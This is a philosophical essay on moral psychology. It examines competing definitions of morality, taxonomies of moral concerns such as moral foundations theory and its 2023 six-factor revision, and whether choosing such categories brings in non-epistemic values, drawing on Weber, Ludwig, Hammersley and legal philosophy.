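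Stich (2024), in *The Cognitive Science of Moral Judgment and the Tower of Babel Problem*, shows that rival researchers used different tests for whether a judgment is moral. Turiel asked whether an authority could make the act all right, and left out punishment because people punish breaches of convention too. Haidt and his colleagues asked about punishment but not authority. Shweder had asked eight questions, including whether the act was a sin and whether it would be wrong if done in secret. These tests probably sort judgments differently, so Haidt's results do not refute Turiel's hypothesis, which was about the answers to Turiel's questions.

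Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues have since presented similar stories to people in Mongolia and China and asked them questions close to Turiel's, as well as questions about harm. Participants' answers still fit the moral pattern for many of the acts they called harmless. This supports Haidt, although two studies cannot settle the question for all cultures.

Researchers sympathetic to Turiel answer that people often see harm where experimenters see none. Shaun Nichols found that people judge a dinner guest who spits in his own glass and then drinks from it much as they judge a moral offender, but he did not ask whether anyone suffered. Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated the experiment with that question added, and 71% of their participants said the spitting negatively affected the other guests. This is a fair criticism of Nichols, but it is weaker against Haidt, who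 did ask whether anyone suffered.

### Morality defined by its function

Haidt concluded that a definition should identify moral systems by what they do, not by listing which concerns are moral. He defined them as sets of values, norms, practices, institutions and evolved mechanisms that together "suppress or regulate self-interest and make cooperative societies possible". Under this definition, loyalty and purity can qualify as moral on the same terms as fairness.

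The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the definition of morality raises several problems for definitions of this kind. Many judgments that help societies flourish, such as which side of the road to drive on, are plainly not moral ones. Some actual moralities also work badly. For example, a code that demands blood feuds may tear a society apart. Haidt could reply that a moral code can have a function it performs badly, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood.

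The encyclopedia also suggests that theorists who define morality by its function often describe the function they think it ought to serve. The phrase "cooperative societies" in Haidt's definition does sound approving, but a band of slave raiders can cooperate very well, and a researcher can apply the definition to their code without admiring it.

### Dahl's definition and a reply

Dahl thinks that these disputes drag on because psychologists leave their definitions unstated and so end up talking about different things. He describes four common ways of defining morality and finds difficulties with each:

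- **Linguistic.** Morality is whatever people call "moral". But people use the word in many ways.
- **Functionalist.** Morality is whatever serves a certain social function. But the consequences of an act may be unclear until long afterwards, and researchers cannot wait that long to find out whether they have been studying morality.
- **Evaluating.** Morality is the collection of right actions. But psychologists have no special tools for telling which actions are right.
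- **Normative.** Morality covers all judgments about right and wrong. But this stretches the word well beyond its everyday use.

Stich gives evidence of how much people's use of the word "moral" varies. Jennifer Cole Wright and colleagues asked people to label an issue "moral" if they thought its rightness or wrongness was non-negotiable and objectively grounded, and gave them examples. 72% still called the death penalty a non-moral issue, and 10% said the same of rape. Some researchers doubt that Chinese has a good word for "morality", and others report that Hindi has none.

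In *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality*, researchers in Turiel's tradition also warn that the linguistic approach makes morality relativistic, since whatever a group deems moral is then moral. That would be a problem if the researcher were trying to find out what is right, but a researcher can record what a group classifies as moral without agreeing with the group.

Dahl defines morality as "obligatory concerns with others' welfare, rights, fairness, and justice", together with the reasoning, judgments, emotions and actions that arise from them. An obligatory concern differs from an obligatory act, since people may think they must always care about others' welfare without thinking they must always help.

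Dahl's definition is nearly the same as Turiel's, but he claims less for it. He offers it as a technical definition, to make clear what researchers are talking about, and does not say that it is the only correct one. He also does not assume that philosophers agree about what morality is.

Giner-Sorolla, Myers and Rottman (2023), in *Reply to Dahl*, doubt that researchers need a definition nearly as often as Dahl thinks. Take the theory that disgust makes people more inclined to punish unusual sexual behaviour. Whether this is true doesn't depend on anyone calling the disgust, the behaviour or the punishment "moral". The label organises research, and mostly concerns encyclopedists, journal editors and funding bodies. One exception is the theory that attitudes with a moral basis are harder to change. For that theory, they suggest, researchers can ask participants which of their attitudes are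 moral.

Research on disgust and punishment doesn't depend on a definition of "moral" in the way a taxonomy of moral concerns does. Whether there are five kinds of moral concern depends on what counts as moral. If psychologists adopted Dahl's definition, much of the purity category would drop off the list, even though nobody would have learned anything new about purity. Editors and funding bodies also matter because they help decide which concerns researchers study next.

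### A hat in a Spanish procession

Giner-Sorolla and colleagues also suggest their own functional definition, on which an act is more moral the more it serves a larger group, such as a nation, at the expense of a smaller one, such as a family, as long as the larger group is an "appropriate" one. They illustrate it with a case from twentieth-century Spain. A member of a radical left party refuses to take off his hat as the Eucharist passes in a procession. The believers around him, who hold that it is literally the body of Christ, condemn him. The question is whether their condemnation is a moral judgment.

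| Definition | Is the condemnation moral? |
|---|---|
| Hare's form | Yes, if they think every man present must uncover his head, whatever his other reasons |
| Warnock's content | Only if they think the insult affects human happiness or interests |
| Turiel's test | Only if they think no authority could have made the act all right, here or anywhere else |
| Dahl's definition | Only if their concern is for someone's welfare, rights or fair treatment |
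| Shweder's three ethics | Yes, under divinity and probably community |
| Haidt's function | Yes, if such rules help to hold their society together |
| Linguistic | Yes, if they would call the act immoral and not just sacrilegious |
| Evaluating | Only if he really ought to have taken off his hat |
| Normative | Yes, and so is a complaint about his manners |

Turiel's test gives different results depending on how the researcher describes the act. A bishop could presumably announce that men may keep their hats on in church, and many believers would accept this, but he could not make it all right to insult Christ. The same applies to Foot's rude visitor. By convention, wearing a hat indoors shows disrespect, but the convention only settles how to insult someone, and people can still think the insult is wrong.

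Dahl is defining a kind of concern, so God counts as one of the "others" whose rights matter if the believers think God has a right to their respect. An atheist psychologist can report that belief without sharing it. If believers object only because people must not profane holy things, their concern is not moral in Dahl's sense, however seriously they take it.

Giner-Sorolla and colleagues count the condemnation as moral because it affirms Catholic Spain at the expense of individual freedom or a minority party. They add that it is moral in the psychological sense, whatever psychologists may think of it. Yet the radical may believe that he is acting for the workers of the world, who are more numerous than the Catholics of Spain. If the researcher decides which of these is the "appropriate" larger group, his or her own view of the quarrel may settle the answer. Researchers who call the condemnation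 moral and the defiance merely eccentric have favoured one side, whether or not they meant to. Hare's definition has an advantage here, because the radical's refusal to honour the Church can be as universal and overriding as the believers' demand that he honour it.

### Is there a boundary to find?

Stich thinks there is probably no boundary of morality for psychologists to discover, which would leave them to choose one. Better tests for Covid helped doctors because there was a single illness to detect. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley have argued that the judgments people intuitively call moral have no such unity, and differ widely in their psychology, neural basis and function. Sackris and Larsen, in *Are there “Moral” Judgments?*, also find serious shortcomings in attempts to say what makes moral judgments distinct.

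Stich concludes that there is no such thing as moral judgment, only several different things that researchers study under one name. He recommends following altruism research, where most researchers now accept that "altruism" covers many phenomena and no longer argue about which is the real one.

Stich's conclusion is more sceptical than the one he reached with Machery, which was that it is not yet clear from the evidence whether moral judgments form a natural kind. Machery and Ron Mallon have also raised doubts, arguing that morality in a narrow sense probably did not evolve biologically. But Victor Kumar argues that moral judgment is a natural kind, and points out that the features of a natural kind can occur together without doing so in every case.

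Moral foundations theory is open to Stich's criticism. Its questionnaire includes the statement that people should not do things that revolt others, even if no one is harmed. Haidt, Graham and their colleagues count any answer, including strong disagreement, as a moral judgment. Stich could find no argument for this and presumes it seemed obvious to them. They may be right, but what seems obvious to a questionnaire's writers is weak evidence about what counts as moral.

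If Stich is right, no discovery will show that one definition marks the true boundary of morality, which seems to be what the strong choice claim requires. But researchers with a particular question can still have epistemic reasons to prefer one definition. Linda Skitka has found that people who regard an attitude as a core moral conviction are less tolerant of disagreement about it and more willing to accept violence to get their way. A psychologist who wants to predict intolerance therefore has a good reason to let participants say which of their convictions are moral, whether or not those convictions are sound.

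This argument lends less support to a taxonomy meant to cover all of morality, because such a taxonomy isn't designed for a single research question. A definition useful for predicting intolerance may be a poor guide to how children learn rules.

### Does adopting a definition take a moral judgment?

In *Questioning origins*, Rebekka Hufendiek (2025) argues that every available concept of morality brings in ethical or metaethical assumptions, even when a researcher picks it for convenience. In her examples from research on evolution, Patricia Churchland traces morality to the attachment of mammals to their young, and Philip Kitcher traces it to campfire discussions in which early humans made rules to correct failures of altruism. They could agree about what happened, but they disagree about which of these was the beginning of morality.

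Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell leave purity and authority out of the core moral norms because, they say, these became relevant only in the last few thousand years. Hufendiek thinks the evidence for this is thin and that the result is suspiciously convenient for egalitarians.

Hufendiek makes a good case against people who claim to have found the true origin of morality. But ethical and metaethical assumptions differ. A psychologist who thinks that emotions are part of moral judgment has taken a position in metaethics, but can still hold any view about whether a particular act, such as a widow eating fish, is wrong. A psychologist can also write "by 'moral' I mean concerns about welfare and rights" without claiming that other concerns matter less.

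The definitions also differ in how they depend on values. The evaluating definition is value-laden in the rational sense, because applying it requires judging which actions are right. Kohlberg's ranking of stages is too, as he said himself. Frankena's definition is value-laden in this sense when people adopt it to improve morality, but not when they adopt it to improve a theory. Researchers can apply the other definitions without making moral judgments if they only report what participants think, not who is right.

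Critics of Turiel's definition of morality usually object to what influenced it. In 2007 Haidt and Joseph accused politically liberal researchers, including themselves, of narrowing morality to harm and fairness. If they are right, liberal values influenced the definition, but that does not make it wrong. Stich adds that liberal researchers already knew that other cultures have strict rules about food, clothing and gender. The disagreement was over whether to call those rules moral, and finding more of them could not settle it.

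The wider definitions also arose partly from a non-epistemic motive. Shweder wanted to do justice to people whom Western psychologists had overlooked, which is an admirable aim. The linguistic approach keeps the researcher's own values out of the classification, but someone still has to decide whose usage to follow. Stich cites a study in which American Mormons, Muslims, Hindus, Jews and secular people differed strikingly over which judgments were moral.

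Dahl's definition has the best claim to have been chosen for epistemic reasons, since he wants to help researchers understand one another. But it can still affect things that people value, because "moral" is not an ordinary technical term like "berry" in botany. Midgley thought that its central function was to mark a certain seriousness and importance. A psychologist who says that a widow's diet is not a moral matter may mean only that it falls outside a definition, but the widow's neighbours in Bhubaneswar would take this to mean that her diet is not serious.

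## Dividing the moral domain into categories

People who agree about what counts as moral can still disagree about how to divide the moral domain. Depending on the taxonomy, stealing a neighbour's bicycle is a case of harm, an offence against property or a breach of fairness, though people who use these taxonomies all agree that it is wrong.

### One category or seven

The shortest list has one item, harm. The psychologists Kurt Gray, Liane Young and Adam Waytz proposed in 2012 that people judge an act immoral when they perceive someone intentionally making someone else suffer. Their theory is called dyadic morality because it requires a pair, an agent and a victim. They think that people who condemn incest or flag burning perceive a victim, such as the family or the nation, even when an experimenter tells them there isn't one. In 2014 Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward asked people whether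 some apparently harmless wrongs had victims. People who had to answer quickly saw more victims than people who could take their time, which suggests that they weren't inventing victims afterwards to justify their judgments.

Graham and colleagues compare this theory to Procrustes, the mythical blacksmith who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to make them fit the bed. They share Dahl's worry that "harm" will stretch to cover anything people think is bad. They also cite findings they think the theory cannot explain, such as evidence that people judge more harshly when they feel disgusted for some unrelated reason. But when Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled the experiments in 2015, they found a very small effect, which disappeared once they allowed for unpublished results. A better example is that people give more weight to intent when they judge assault than when they judge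 incest. Gray could still reply that people think differently about different kinds of harm.

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry divides morality into seven kinds of rule. His theory, morality as cooperation, starts from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do. Curry argues that humans have faced several distinct problems of cooperation, and that each produced its own kind of moral rule: help your family, help your group, return favours, be brave, defer to superiors, divide disputed goods fairly, and respect other people's property. In 2019 Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for moral evaluations of these seven kinds of behaviour. They found 962, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a show of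 dominance.

This is strong evidence that people nearly everywhere approve of these seven things, but weaker evidence that morality has seven parts, because Curry and his colleagues looked for the seven they had predicted. If they had treated helping family and helping the group as a single category, they would presumably have found that people approve of that too.

Curry's list overlaps with much of Haidt's, but it adds bravery and property, separates family from group, and has no category for purity.

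### What it takes to be a foundation

Critics also told Graham and colleagues that the five foundations were arbitrary because Haidt and Joseph had drawn their list from a handful of works. In 2007 the researchers behind the theory offered $1,000 to anyone who could establish a new foundation, or show that they should merge or drop an old one. Nobody won the full prize, but three entries earned $500 each by making a case for liberty, dislike of waste, and ownership.

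In 2013 Graham and colleagues proposed five criteria for a foundation, modelled on the psychologist Paul Ekman's criteria for basic emotions such as fear and anger.

| Criterion | What evidence can show | What researchers still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| People often judge third parties by it | Whether people gossip about breaches that do not affect them | How often, and in how many communities |
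| Reactions are quick and emotional | Response times, facial movements, brain activity | Which words and pictures represent the concern |
| It is culturally widespread | Whether ethnographers report it | How many exceptions to allow, and which societies matter most |
| People are innately prepared to learn it | Early signs in infants and in other primates | Whether to accept a concern that lacks one or both |
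| An evolutionary model explains its advantage | Whether the model works and fits what biologists know | Which model to accept when biologists disagree |

All five criteria are empirical, because research bears on each, and none depends on whether a concern is admirable. But Graham and colleagues set no threshold, and say that a concern may meet the criteria to a greater or lesser degree, just as an emotion may meet Ekman's.

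Graham and colleagues knew of no evidence for sanctity in infants or other primates. They pointed instead to "cooties", a children's game about contagion that appears around age seven or eight without encouragement from adults. They had no evidence from infants for authority either. Ownership had a possible precursor in the way animals guard their territories, and the anthropologist Polly Wiessner had noted that ownership matters even to the !Kung, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa. Yet in 2013 sanctity was on the list and ownership was only a candidate. Graham and colleagues may have had good reasons for treating the two differently, but the criteria alone do not explain it.

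They also leave room for judgment about culture. Graham and colleagues think hunter-gatherers deserve extra weight because they may live more as early humans did. Hunter-gatherers are generally egalitarian, which seems to count against authority as a foundation. Graham and colleagues reply that these societies have to work to stop individuals from dominating the group, and that hierarchies appear quickly once people take up farming. This is plausible. But if societies that respect authority and societies that resist it both support the foundation, it is hard to see which society could count against it.

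The five criteria also concern whether a moral concern is basic, not where it ends and the next one begins. To draw those boundaries, Graham and colleagues also required a new foundation to be distinct from the existing ones. Equality did not meet this requirement. They did not doubt that something about equality is innate, but thought fairness already covered it, since people who want rewards to match contributions will want equal shares when everyone has contributed the same amount. They also thought that anger at bullies might belong to liberty.

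Graham and colleagues compare dividing the moral domain to counting planets. Millions of objects orbit the sun, and astronomers had to decide which were important enough to call planets. The comparison is a good one because Pluto exists whatever astronomers call it, but observation could not have settled how big a planet has to be. Graham and colleagues want to keep the concerns that are most helpful for understanding moral thought and disagreement. Which concerns those are will depend partly on whose disagreements a researcher wants to understand.

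### From five categories to six

Ten years later Haidt and Graham changed their minds about equality. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), which they wrote with Atari and three others, presents a new questionnaire and tests it in 25 populations. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes most of the people psychologists study.) The questionnaire replaces the fairness category with equality, which concerns equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, which concerns rewards that match merit or contribution.

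The team wrote 116 statements for the six categories, tested them on people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and cut the number in stages to 50. They then asked 3,902 people in 19 other countries to rate how well each statement described them. The team kept 36 of the 50, six for each category.

To choose among the statements, they used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups, called factors, of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. If people who strongly agree that everyone should earn the same also strongly agree that everyone should have the same resources, those two statements probably measure the same thing.

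Equality and proportionality were largely separate. The average correlation between people's scores on the two was 0.21 across the 19 countries, where 0 would mean the scores were unrelated and 1 that they matched perfectly. The correlation ranged from -0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. In Belgium, knowing how much someone cares about equality is almost no help in predicting how much they care about merit. A single questionnaire score for fairness hides this separation, which is a good epistemic reason to split the category.

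There is less reason to think that six is the right number. Atari and colleagues chose six factors before they ran the analysis, and dropped 14 statements that fitted more than one. The six factors might still not have appeared, so finding them is some evidence for the categories. But the team had written and selected its statements with six categories in mind.

Atari and colleagues kept some statements that fitted another category better than the one they were assigned to. A statement about loyalty among the members of a sports team fitted the authority factor better than the loyalty factor, and one about treating the human body as a temple fitted authority better than purity. A narrower set of statements would have given tidier results, but they reasonably wanted each category to cover a broad range of concerns. The line between loyalty and authority is therefore partly their choice.

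The six categories also group together. In 16 of the 19 countries, all six formed a single cluster. In an American sample they formed two, with care and equality in one and the other four in the second. The same research programme therefore supports six kinds of moral concern, or two, or one, depending on how finely the concerns are divided and which population is studied.

Research on the older questionnaire is no more settled. Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory*, found support for five factors across 30 societies, although individual questions related to the factors differently in different places. Atari and colleagues cite a study of 27 countries in which people's patterns of answers differed too much for researchers to compare their scores. A British study found only two factors, compassion and traditionalism.

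Most of this discretion doesn't involve moral or political values. A psychologist who prefers 36 statements to 50 usually wants to avoid tiring participants. Values may have had more influence on the decision to split fairness, since some critics had complained that the theory ignored systemic inequality. Even if that complaint was partly political, it led the team to a better measure, and the Belgian correlation would be the same no matter who had asked for the split.

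### Which wrongs go together

Another way to divide the moral domain is to find out how ordinary people divide it. Landy and Bartels (2017), in *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, told 372 Americans that someone had done one thing, such as edging ahead of another person in a long line, and asked how likely that person was to do something else, such as drive past an injured man. If people expect someone who does the first to do the second, they presumably see the two acts as related.

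The acts included seven violations of each of the five foundations and seven of liberty. Earlier participants had rated the six kinds about equally wrong, so people could not simply be predicting that a very bad person would do another very bad thing. Landy and Bartels also included some acts that were only rude and some that were neither immoral nor rude, such as parasailing.

Haidt and his colleagues usually put care and fairness together, because both protect individuals, and put loyalty, authority and sanctity together, because they bind people into groups. Landy and Bartels's participants divided them differently. They thought that someone who had failed to help a person in need was slightly more likely to defy authority than to cheat (56% against 52%, averaging over both directions of inference). Care, fairness, loyalty, authority and politeness formed one group, which Landy and Bartels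 called propriety, while purity and liberty were each separate.

In a later study, Landy and Bartels told participants about one act and asked which of two others the same person was more likely to commit. They used cases where their own grouping and one based on moral foundations theory implied different choices, and 74% of the participants' choices matched the Landy and Bartels grouping. That grouping still did better, but by a smaller margin, when they allowed for how common each act was.

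Participants barely treated purity violations as a group. They put the chance that someone who had committed one purity violation would commit another at 36%, about the same as when one violation concerned purity and the other care (37%). The purity violations were often bizarre, and people don't expect bizarre acts from anyone, even someone who has already committed a violation.

Landy and Bartels had still chosen their acts from Haidt's categories, so a concern missing from those categories could not appear in the results. They name honesty as a likely omission. They also doubt that their findings are a problem for moral foundations theory, because what people value differs from what they expect of others. Someone may care much more about fairness than authority and still conclude that a man who calls his boss an idiot will probably jump the queue.

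The evidence seems to favour different divisions of the moral domain for different questions. A psychologist who wants to know which values go together has reason to use Haidt's grouping, at least in the United States, while one who wants to know how people predict bad behaviour has reason to use Landy and Bartels's.

### One hundred complaints

The choice of categories can make a large practical difference even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a town council receives 100 letters complaining about residents' behaviour and has ten hours to discuss them. Forty letters are about injuries, 20 about unequal treatment, 10 about unrewarded effort, 10 about disloyalty, 10 about disrespect for authority and 10 about desecration.

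The letters about disloyalty, disrespect and desecration make up 30% of the total. If the council gives every letter the same amount of time, these letters get three hours. The council could instead sort the letters into moral categories and give each category the same amount of time.

| How the council divides its time | Time for disloyalty, disrespect and desecration | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among letters | 3 hours | 30% |
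| Equally among the five foundations | 6 hours | 60% |
| Equally among the six categories of 2023 | 5 hours | 50% |
| Equally among the categories in Turiel's definition | None | 0% |

The five foundations group unequal treatment and unrewarded effort under fairness, so the other three concerns make up three of the five categories. The 2023 questionnaire separates equality from proportionality, so those three concerns make up three of six. Turiel's definition covers none of the three, so all 30 letters go to whoever handles convention.

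The council caused the jump from 30% to 60% by giving equal time to categories instead of letters, so the five foundations are not to blame. Dividing fairness in two accounts for the fall from 60% to 50%. The fall to nothing comes from the definition of morality, which is set before the domain is divided. Under Landy and Bartels's grouping, ninety letters would fall under propriety and ten under purity, and the council would spend five hours on desecration.

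It is a mistake to treat evidence that a category exists as a reason to give it as much weight as every other category. Psychologists mostly avoid this mistake by reporting a separate score for each category. But anyone who averages all 36 answers in the 2023 questionnaire gives the six categories equal weight, whether or not they mean to.

### Two foundations against five

The best-known finding of moral foundations theory is that liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives rely on all five foundations. Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek reported it in 2009, using four methods. They asked people how relevant various considerations were to their moral judgments, whether they agreed with certain moral statements, and how much money they would want for breaking taboos. They also counted words in the sermons of liberal and conservative churches.

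All four methods gave the same pattern. People across the political spectrum valued care and fairness highly, liberals slightly more than conservatives. Loyalty, authority and sanctity mattered little to strong liberals and steadily more to people further right. Among 80,322 Americans who answered questions on the researchers' website, conservatism correlated at -0.35 with care, -0.44 with fairness, 0.47 with loyalty, 0.56 with authority and 0.58 with sanctity. The correlations had the same signs, but were often weaker, in all 11 other world regions for which Graham and colleagues give figures.

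Part of this finding depends on what the researchers called fairness. Ravi Iyer, a member of the team, pointed out in 2009 that their fairness questions were mostly about equality. When Atari and colleagues measured equality and proportionality separately, people on the right cared less about equality and more about proportionality. If the original questions had been about whether hard workers get what they deserve, the researchers would probably have found that conservatives care more about fairness than liberals do.

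The count of two foundations against five depends on the division even more. Iyer also wondered whether loyalty and authority needed to be separate. If they were merged, liberals would rely mainly on two foundations out of four. In the 2023 questionnaire, they would rely mainly on two out of six. If Gray is right, liberals and conservatives both rely on one. The psychologists Ronnie Janoff-Bulman and Sana Sheikh think Haidt's list leaves out a concern for social justice within the group, and adding it might have given liberals a third foundation.

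Defenders of the theory have a good reply. Graham and colleagues say that Haidt and Joseph drew up the list to compare cultures, not to fit American politics. More importantly, the political difference appears in judgments of particular acts, before anyone counts categories. Landy (2016), in *Representations of moral violations*, describes a study in which Scott Clifford and colleagues asked people how wrong various acts were. Conservatives judged disloyal, disrespectful and impure acts more harshly than liberals did, while politics had little relation to how people judged cruelty and cheating. Merging loyalty and authority into one category would not change these judgments.

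Landy's own three studies, with about 250 Americans each, supported his prediction that political conservatism would be associated with thinking that violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity are harmful in themselves, as well as wrong. The results fit both Haidt's view that conservatives have more moral foundations than liberals and Gray's view that they have the same single foundation but see harm in more places.

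The reply therefore upholds most of the finding. Conservatives do object more to certain acts, and researchers who use different lists can all accept this. But it does not show that conservatives have a broader morality, because how broad a morality looks depends on which acts the researchers choose and how they group them. Clifford and colleagues wrote their examples to fit the foundations. If they had also asked about weekend flights and ethnic jokes, liberals might have seemed to have the broader morality.

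### Ludwig's argument

If the truth of "liberals care more about fairness" depends on how researchers divide up fairness, and if values influence how they divide it, then perhaps values influence what is true. Ludwig (2015), in *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal*, gives a general argument of this kind. By an ontological choice he means a choice about which kinds of things to recognise, such as which animals form a species or which conditions count as depression. His argument runs as follows:

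1. Whether scientific statements are true or false depends on ontological choices.
2. Ontological choices depend on non-epistemic values.
3. Therefore, whether scientific statements are true or false depends on non-epistemic values.
4. If it does, philosophers should reject the value-free ideal.
5. Therefore, they should reject it.

Ludwig supports the opening premise with an example about tigers. Suppose the San Diego Zoo has Bengal tigers and Sumatran tigers. They can produce fertile offspring together, so biologists who define a species by interbreeding will say the zoo has one species of tiger. Biologists who define a species as the smallest distinguishable group with a shared line of descent will say it has two, and further observation of the tigers would not settle the disagreement.

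He has two reasons for thinking that values affect such choices. First, values shape what scientists want to explain. The interbreeding definition allowed biologists to tell apart mosquitoes that look alike, and so to explain where malaria occurred in Europe. They count this as a great success partly because people care about malaria. Second, a choice of categories can have consequences. Recognising the Alabama sturgeon as a separate species meant putting it on the endangered list. An industrial lobby along the Alabama River fought this for years, until a lawsuit in 2000 secured protection for the fish.

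Ludwig usually says only that ontological choices *often* depend on non-epistemic values, and his examples support no more than that. So he should conclude only that the truth of scientific statements often depends on values.

Ludwig can accept that evidence can favour one division over another, as the low correlation between equality and proportionality favours separating them. He agrees that some categories are more useful to scientists than others, and that finding out which takes research. He denies only that a single division is best for every purpose in biology or psychology. Moral psychology seems to support him, since Haidt's grouping suits one question and Landy and Bartels's suits another.

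But the reply does weaken another part of Ludwig's argument. If evidence can settle which division is best for a given question, values may enter only through the choice of question, which defenders of the value-free ideal have always accepted. To challenge their view, Ludwig needs cases in which scientists have chosen their question and the evidence still leaves several divisions open. Moral psychologists may well face such cases now, as inevitability arguments assume, but Ludwig's examples do not show that they always will.

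A stronger reply is that once a statement's categories are fixed, its truth does not depend on anyone's values. If a man is 1.85 metres tall, "His height is more than six" is true in feet and false in metres. A country might choose its units out of national pride, but that choice determines only what the sentence means, and its truth then depends on the man's height. In the same way, "conservatives care more about fairness" means one thing if fairness is equality and another if it is proportionality. Researchers can say which they mean, and their values then make no difference to whether the claim is true.

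Ludwig anticipates part of this. He grants that a biologist can report that the zoo has one species on one definition and two on another. But he argues that scientists cannot avoid ontological choices altogether, because they have to make some before they can collect data. His example is domestic violence. Early researchers in the United States based their definitions mainly on the experience of white middle-class women, and so did not collect data that would have shown what other women went through. They could not have covered every possible definition either, because there are too many, and each contains further terms that need defining.

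He is right about this, and it is a real difference between moral categories and units of length. Researchers cannot convert answers about equality into answers about proportionality the way they can convert feet into metres. If they asked only about equality, they cannot go back and find out what their participants thought about merit. So values can affect what psychologists find out. That is serious, but it does not show that values affect whether a statement with a settled meaning is true.

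Sikorski (2024), in *Values, bias and replicability*, objects to Ludwig's last step. Like Menon and Stegenga, he holds that the value-free ideal can be a good one even if scientists never live up to it. He also thinks that Ludwig's view would excuse bad science. His example is a scientist with tobacco funding who declined to say that smoking three packs a day for twenty years had contributed to someone's lung cancer, because one could not be certain. Sikorski interprets this as choosing an implausibly demanding notion of cause. If scientists may choose their concepts based on their values, it is hard to say what this scientist did wrong.

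Ludwig does not think that every value is legitimate in every part of science, but he admits that he has no full account of which values are legitimate where. Until someone has one, Sikorski's worry is fair, and a version of it could arise in moral psychology. A pollster working for a conservative party could measure fairness by proportionality and report that liberals care less about it, while a pollster working for the other side could measure it by equality and report the reverse, both without falsifying any answers. An honest pollster would ask about both and say which kind of fairness each result concerns.

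## Whether judging a concern important means judging it right

A psychologist who puts purity on a list of moral concerns has judged it important enough to study, but she may also think it is a superstition. Similarly, oncologists think cancer is important without thinking it is good. But scholars disagree about whether judging something important can be separated from judging it right when the subject is how people should live. They have argued about this mostly in sociology, the philosophy of law and political science.

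### Weber on choosing a subject

Max Weber, in *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy* (1904), began by observing that nobody can describe anything completely. Even a single sale has endless features and causes, and nothing in the sale marks some of them as worth knowing. Scholars pick out the few that bear on something they or their contemporaries care about. Weber called this connection value-relevance.

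Finding a subject relevant to one's values is different from approving of it. Weber counted prostitution as a cultural phenomenon as much as religion or money, because all three relate to things that matter to people. A scholar might study prostitution out of sympathy, alarm or disgust. Weber thought that a scholar's values help determine their questions and concepts, but that a sound answer must hold even for people who do not share those values.

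In a later essay, *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (1917), Weber set out the rule now called value neutrality. Researchers must keep the facts, including facts about what other people value, apart from their own view of whether those facts are good or bad. A historian need not share or even respect a religious conviction to find that it transformed an economy.

Weber illustrated the rule with arithmetic. Suppose a statistician studies how often a group of people make mistakes in multiplication. She relies on the multiplication table being correct when she does her own calculations, but in studying these people she treats it only as a rule they have learned. If they had all learned a faulty table, she would have to count how often they followed it correctly. Similarly, a psychologist can measure how closely people follow a rule of purity without asking whether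 the rule is sound.

Weber conceded that nobody can do research in the history of art without understanding works of art, and that this requires the ability to evaluate them. Similarly, a psychologist who could not imagine why anyone would mind a desecrated grave would probably write poor questions about sanctity. But a psychologist can imagine why other people mind without sharing their objection.

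### Neutrality within a framework

Hammersley (2017), in *On the Role of Values in Social Research*, argues that social scientists rejected Weber's principle of value neutrality largely because they misunderstood it. The principle requires researchers to aim only at factual knowledge and to try to keep their other commitments from biasing it. Researchers can still have those commitments, and their findings may help some political parties more than others.

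On Hammersley's account, a framework settles what is at issue without favouring one view of it. People of very different politics want to know how many poor children grow up to be rich, even though they disagree about what the answer should be. How researchers define social mobility may depend partly on their values, so Hammersley wants them to explore what follows from different definitions rather than promote one as the best or the only valid one.

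Moral foundations theory has a mixed record by this standard. Its researchers did what Hammersley asks when they measured equality and proportionality separately. Haidt and Graham did the opposite in 2007, when they urged readers to accept loyalty, authority and sanctity as moral. A neutral version of their article would have described what liberals and conservatives disagree about, both if morality includes these concerns and if it does not.

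Hammersley also allows researchers to draw conditional conclusions about what would be desirable if one accepted certain values. Haidt and Joseph advise supporters of gay marriage to talk to conservatives about stability, and this advice fits the form well enough. A reader who opposes gay marriage can accept the advice as accurate without wanting anyone to follow it.

This defence is weakest on how to choose a framework. Some critics complain that value neutrality has shielded researchers who serve governments and companies from criticism. Hammersley replies that the fault lies in adopting some frameworks and neglecting others, not in neutrality. But he admits that Weber did not deal very effectively with how to choose a framework, and that the problem is hard to solve in practice.

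This admission matters a lot for moral taxonomies. If every moral psychologist had gone on studying only justice, each study might have been perfectly neutral, and the public would still have learned nothing about loyalty. Weber's rule applies to how researchers behave once they have a framework, but many complaints about lists of moral concerns are about which framework the researchers chose.

Weber thought it senseless to seek a permanent classification of culture, because the problems that move people keep changing. He also considered whether psychologists might one day reduce social life to a set of elementary factors, which is close to what Haidt and his colleagues hope to do for morality. He thought such a set would be a useful preliminary for a historian, as a textbook of organic chemistry is for someone studying animals and plants, but would not show which combinations of factors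 were worth explaining.

### Finnis and Dickson on describing law

Legal philosophers have had a parallel debate about whether anyone can say what law is without saying what it is good for. John Finnis argued in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) that nobody can. His first step, which hardly anyone disputes, is that a theorist has to separate the important features of law from the trivial ones to produce a theory rather than a miscellany.

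His next step is more controversial. People under a legal system see it differently. One obeys because the law seems to deserve it, another out of habit, and a third for fear of the police. The theorist has to decide whose point of view is central. Finnis chooses that of a reasonable person who understands what law does for people and why it creates at least a presumptive moral obligation. The central cases of law are then the legal systems that do this for people and create this obligation, and a corrupt or brutal system is law only in a peripheral sense. The theorist can't tell central cases from peripheral ones without a view about what is really good for people.

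In *Descriptive Legal Theory*, Dickson grants that legal theory cannot be value-free, and points out that the leading defenders of descriptive theories grant it too. But she denies that judging a feature of law important to explain (indirect evaluation) requires judging it good or bad (direct evaluation). For example, legal officials' claim to moral authority over everyone within their jurisdiction is important to explain because they will apply the law to people, and may punish them, whether or not the claim is justified.

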